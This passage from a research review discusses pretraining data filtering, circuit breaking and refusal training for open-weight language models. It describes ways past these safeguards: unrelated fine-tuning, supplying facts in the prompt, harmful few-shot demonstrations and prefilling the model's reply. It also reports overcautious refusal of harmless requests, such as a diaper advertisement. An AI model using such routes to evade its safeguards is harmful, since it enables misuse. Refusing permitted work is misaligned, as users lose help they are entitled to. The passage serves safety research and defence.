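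Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, defended against the few-shot prompts better than filtering did, and using both worked well. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge didn't rise. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. That durability probably matters more than a better score on the unmodified model when anyone can download and modify the weights.

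O'Brien and colleagues also tested supplying the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models now did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested worked against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. Filtering therefore protects only against users who don't already have the information. For users who do, the model may add little beyond what they could read themselves, though it might still help them understand it.

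### When filtering makes demonstrations more effective

Filtering pretraining data seems to keep facts out of a model, but it may backfire if the aim is to stop the model from complying with harmful requests at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one trained on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. Both had some instruction tuning. This time the few-shot prompts did contain harmful demonstrations. On average, the filtered model and its variants were substantially more vulnerable to these demonstrations than the unfiltered ones, and only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

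This agrees with what Sam and colleagues found in base models trained only on safe text. *Safety Pretraining* reports a similar result for tuned models after further training on mathematics. Models pretrained on raw web data gave harmful answers 38.8% of the time, while those pretrained only on the safest text did so 43.8% of the time. Adding the rewritten passages to the safe text lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral articles lowered it to 20.0%. The model apparently needed to read about harmful behaviour to learn how to respond to it.

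O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter removes. Precise facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work them out, but it can learn a willingness to help from any page where someone answers a question. A model that has read little harmful text may also treat a harmful request as just another question and copy the helpfulness of the demonstrations. The evidence from few-shot prompts comes from only two small tuned models and their variants, so it shouldn't be treated as conclusive for large base models.

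A model can recover even facts removed from its training text if the remaining text implies them. Li and colleagues showed this with a made-up world of drugs and effects. They removed statements that named a drug for causing a given harmful effect, but kept statements about what each drug does, like those in a leaflet on side effects. After tuning, the model refused direct questions about how to cause harm. When the testers wrote the start of its reply, it gave the right answer 30.6% of the time, because it could work backwards from an effect to the drug that causes it. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that loss was unavoidable, since the permitted questions asked about side effects that the model had never read about.

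A filter can also miss isolated passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents, and that prompts could bring it out. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but all of these models are very small. The main tests covered plain questions and fine-tuning, so they don't show how much medical knowledge a few-shot prompt could bring out.

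### What the protection costs

The most common worry about teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is that it will refuse harmless ones too. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they varied the share of harmful prompts in their mid-training data. With only harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell to zero, but refusals of harmless requests rose sharply and general performance dropped. A mixture of 25% harmful prompts and 75% harmless ones gave the best balance.

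The evidence is mixed on whether *Safety Pretraining* makes models less helpful. In the paper's own test of 300 harmless requests that sound alarming, refusals did not clearly increase after tuning, although its introduction mentions modest effects on helpfulness. Li and colleagues later tested the published tuned model and judged that it refused too much. For example, it declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan and to draft an advertisement for diapers. It was helpful on 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for their own ordinary model and 96.0% for their model with reflections. These models had different tuning data and amounts of pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to safety pretraining alone. The published model did better than the other two, however, when a grader compared its answers with reference answers.

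Sam and colleagues found little loss of ability or helpfulness. Starting the safety material earlier slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests under ordinary decoding, but slightly increased them with SafeBeam.

The main drawback of filtering is that the model loses useful knowledge close to the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced scores in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities. O'Brien and colleagues saw no general decline, and their filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Filtering can also complicate later refusal training. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token filtering didn't have this problem, and it refused medical questions about twice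 as often as the unfiltered model.

### Should developers publish base models?

O'Brien and colleagues list the main benefits of publishing weights as transparency, research and a wider distribution of power over AI. The case for research is especially direct for base models, because outside researchers can't check a developer's account of what tuning adds if they never see the model before tuning. Kissane and colleagues could compare refusal inside base and tuned models only because both sets of weights were public. The work on Olmo 3's training data needed the data to be public too.

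The argument against publishing a base model's weights is that once people have copied them, the developer can't recall them, monitor their use or add safeguards. A base model that complies after a few demonstrations also saves a misuser the work of removing safety tuning. This matters less when the developer publishes the tuned version anyway, because a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can undo most existing safeguards. Withholding only the base model would then hinder researchers considerably and do little to protect the public.

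Methods for teaching refusal have not yet done much to change this. Li and colleagues designed theirs for models that a developer hosts. When they removed the developer's control over fine-tuning and the chat template, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. They describe protecting fully open models as an unsolved problem.

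Filtering offers a better compromise, because a developer can publish a base model that lacks knowledge of a few dangerous subjects and is otherwise nearly as good. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, which were weaker than other open models of similar size, but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. Someone with the right data can still teach a filtered model what it lacks. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a filtered model of protein sequences performed like the unfiltered one after training on the withheld data. But collecting such data takes expertise and money. The datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues drew on cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. A few-shot prompt costs almost nothing, so a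 filter that withstands such prompts at least removes the cheapest route to that knowledge.
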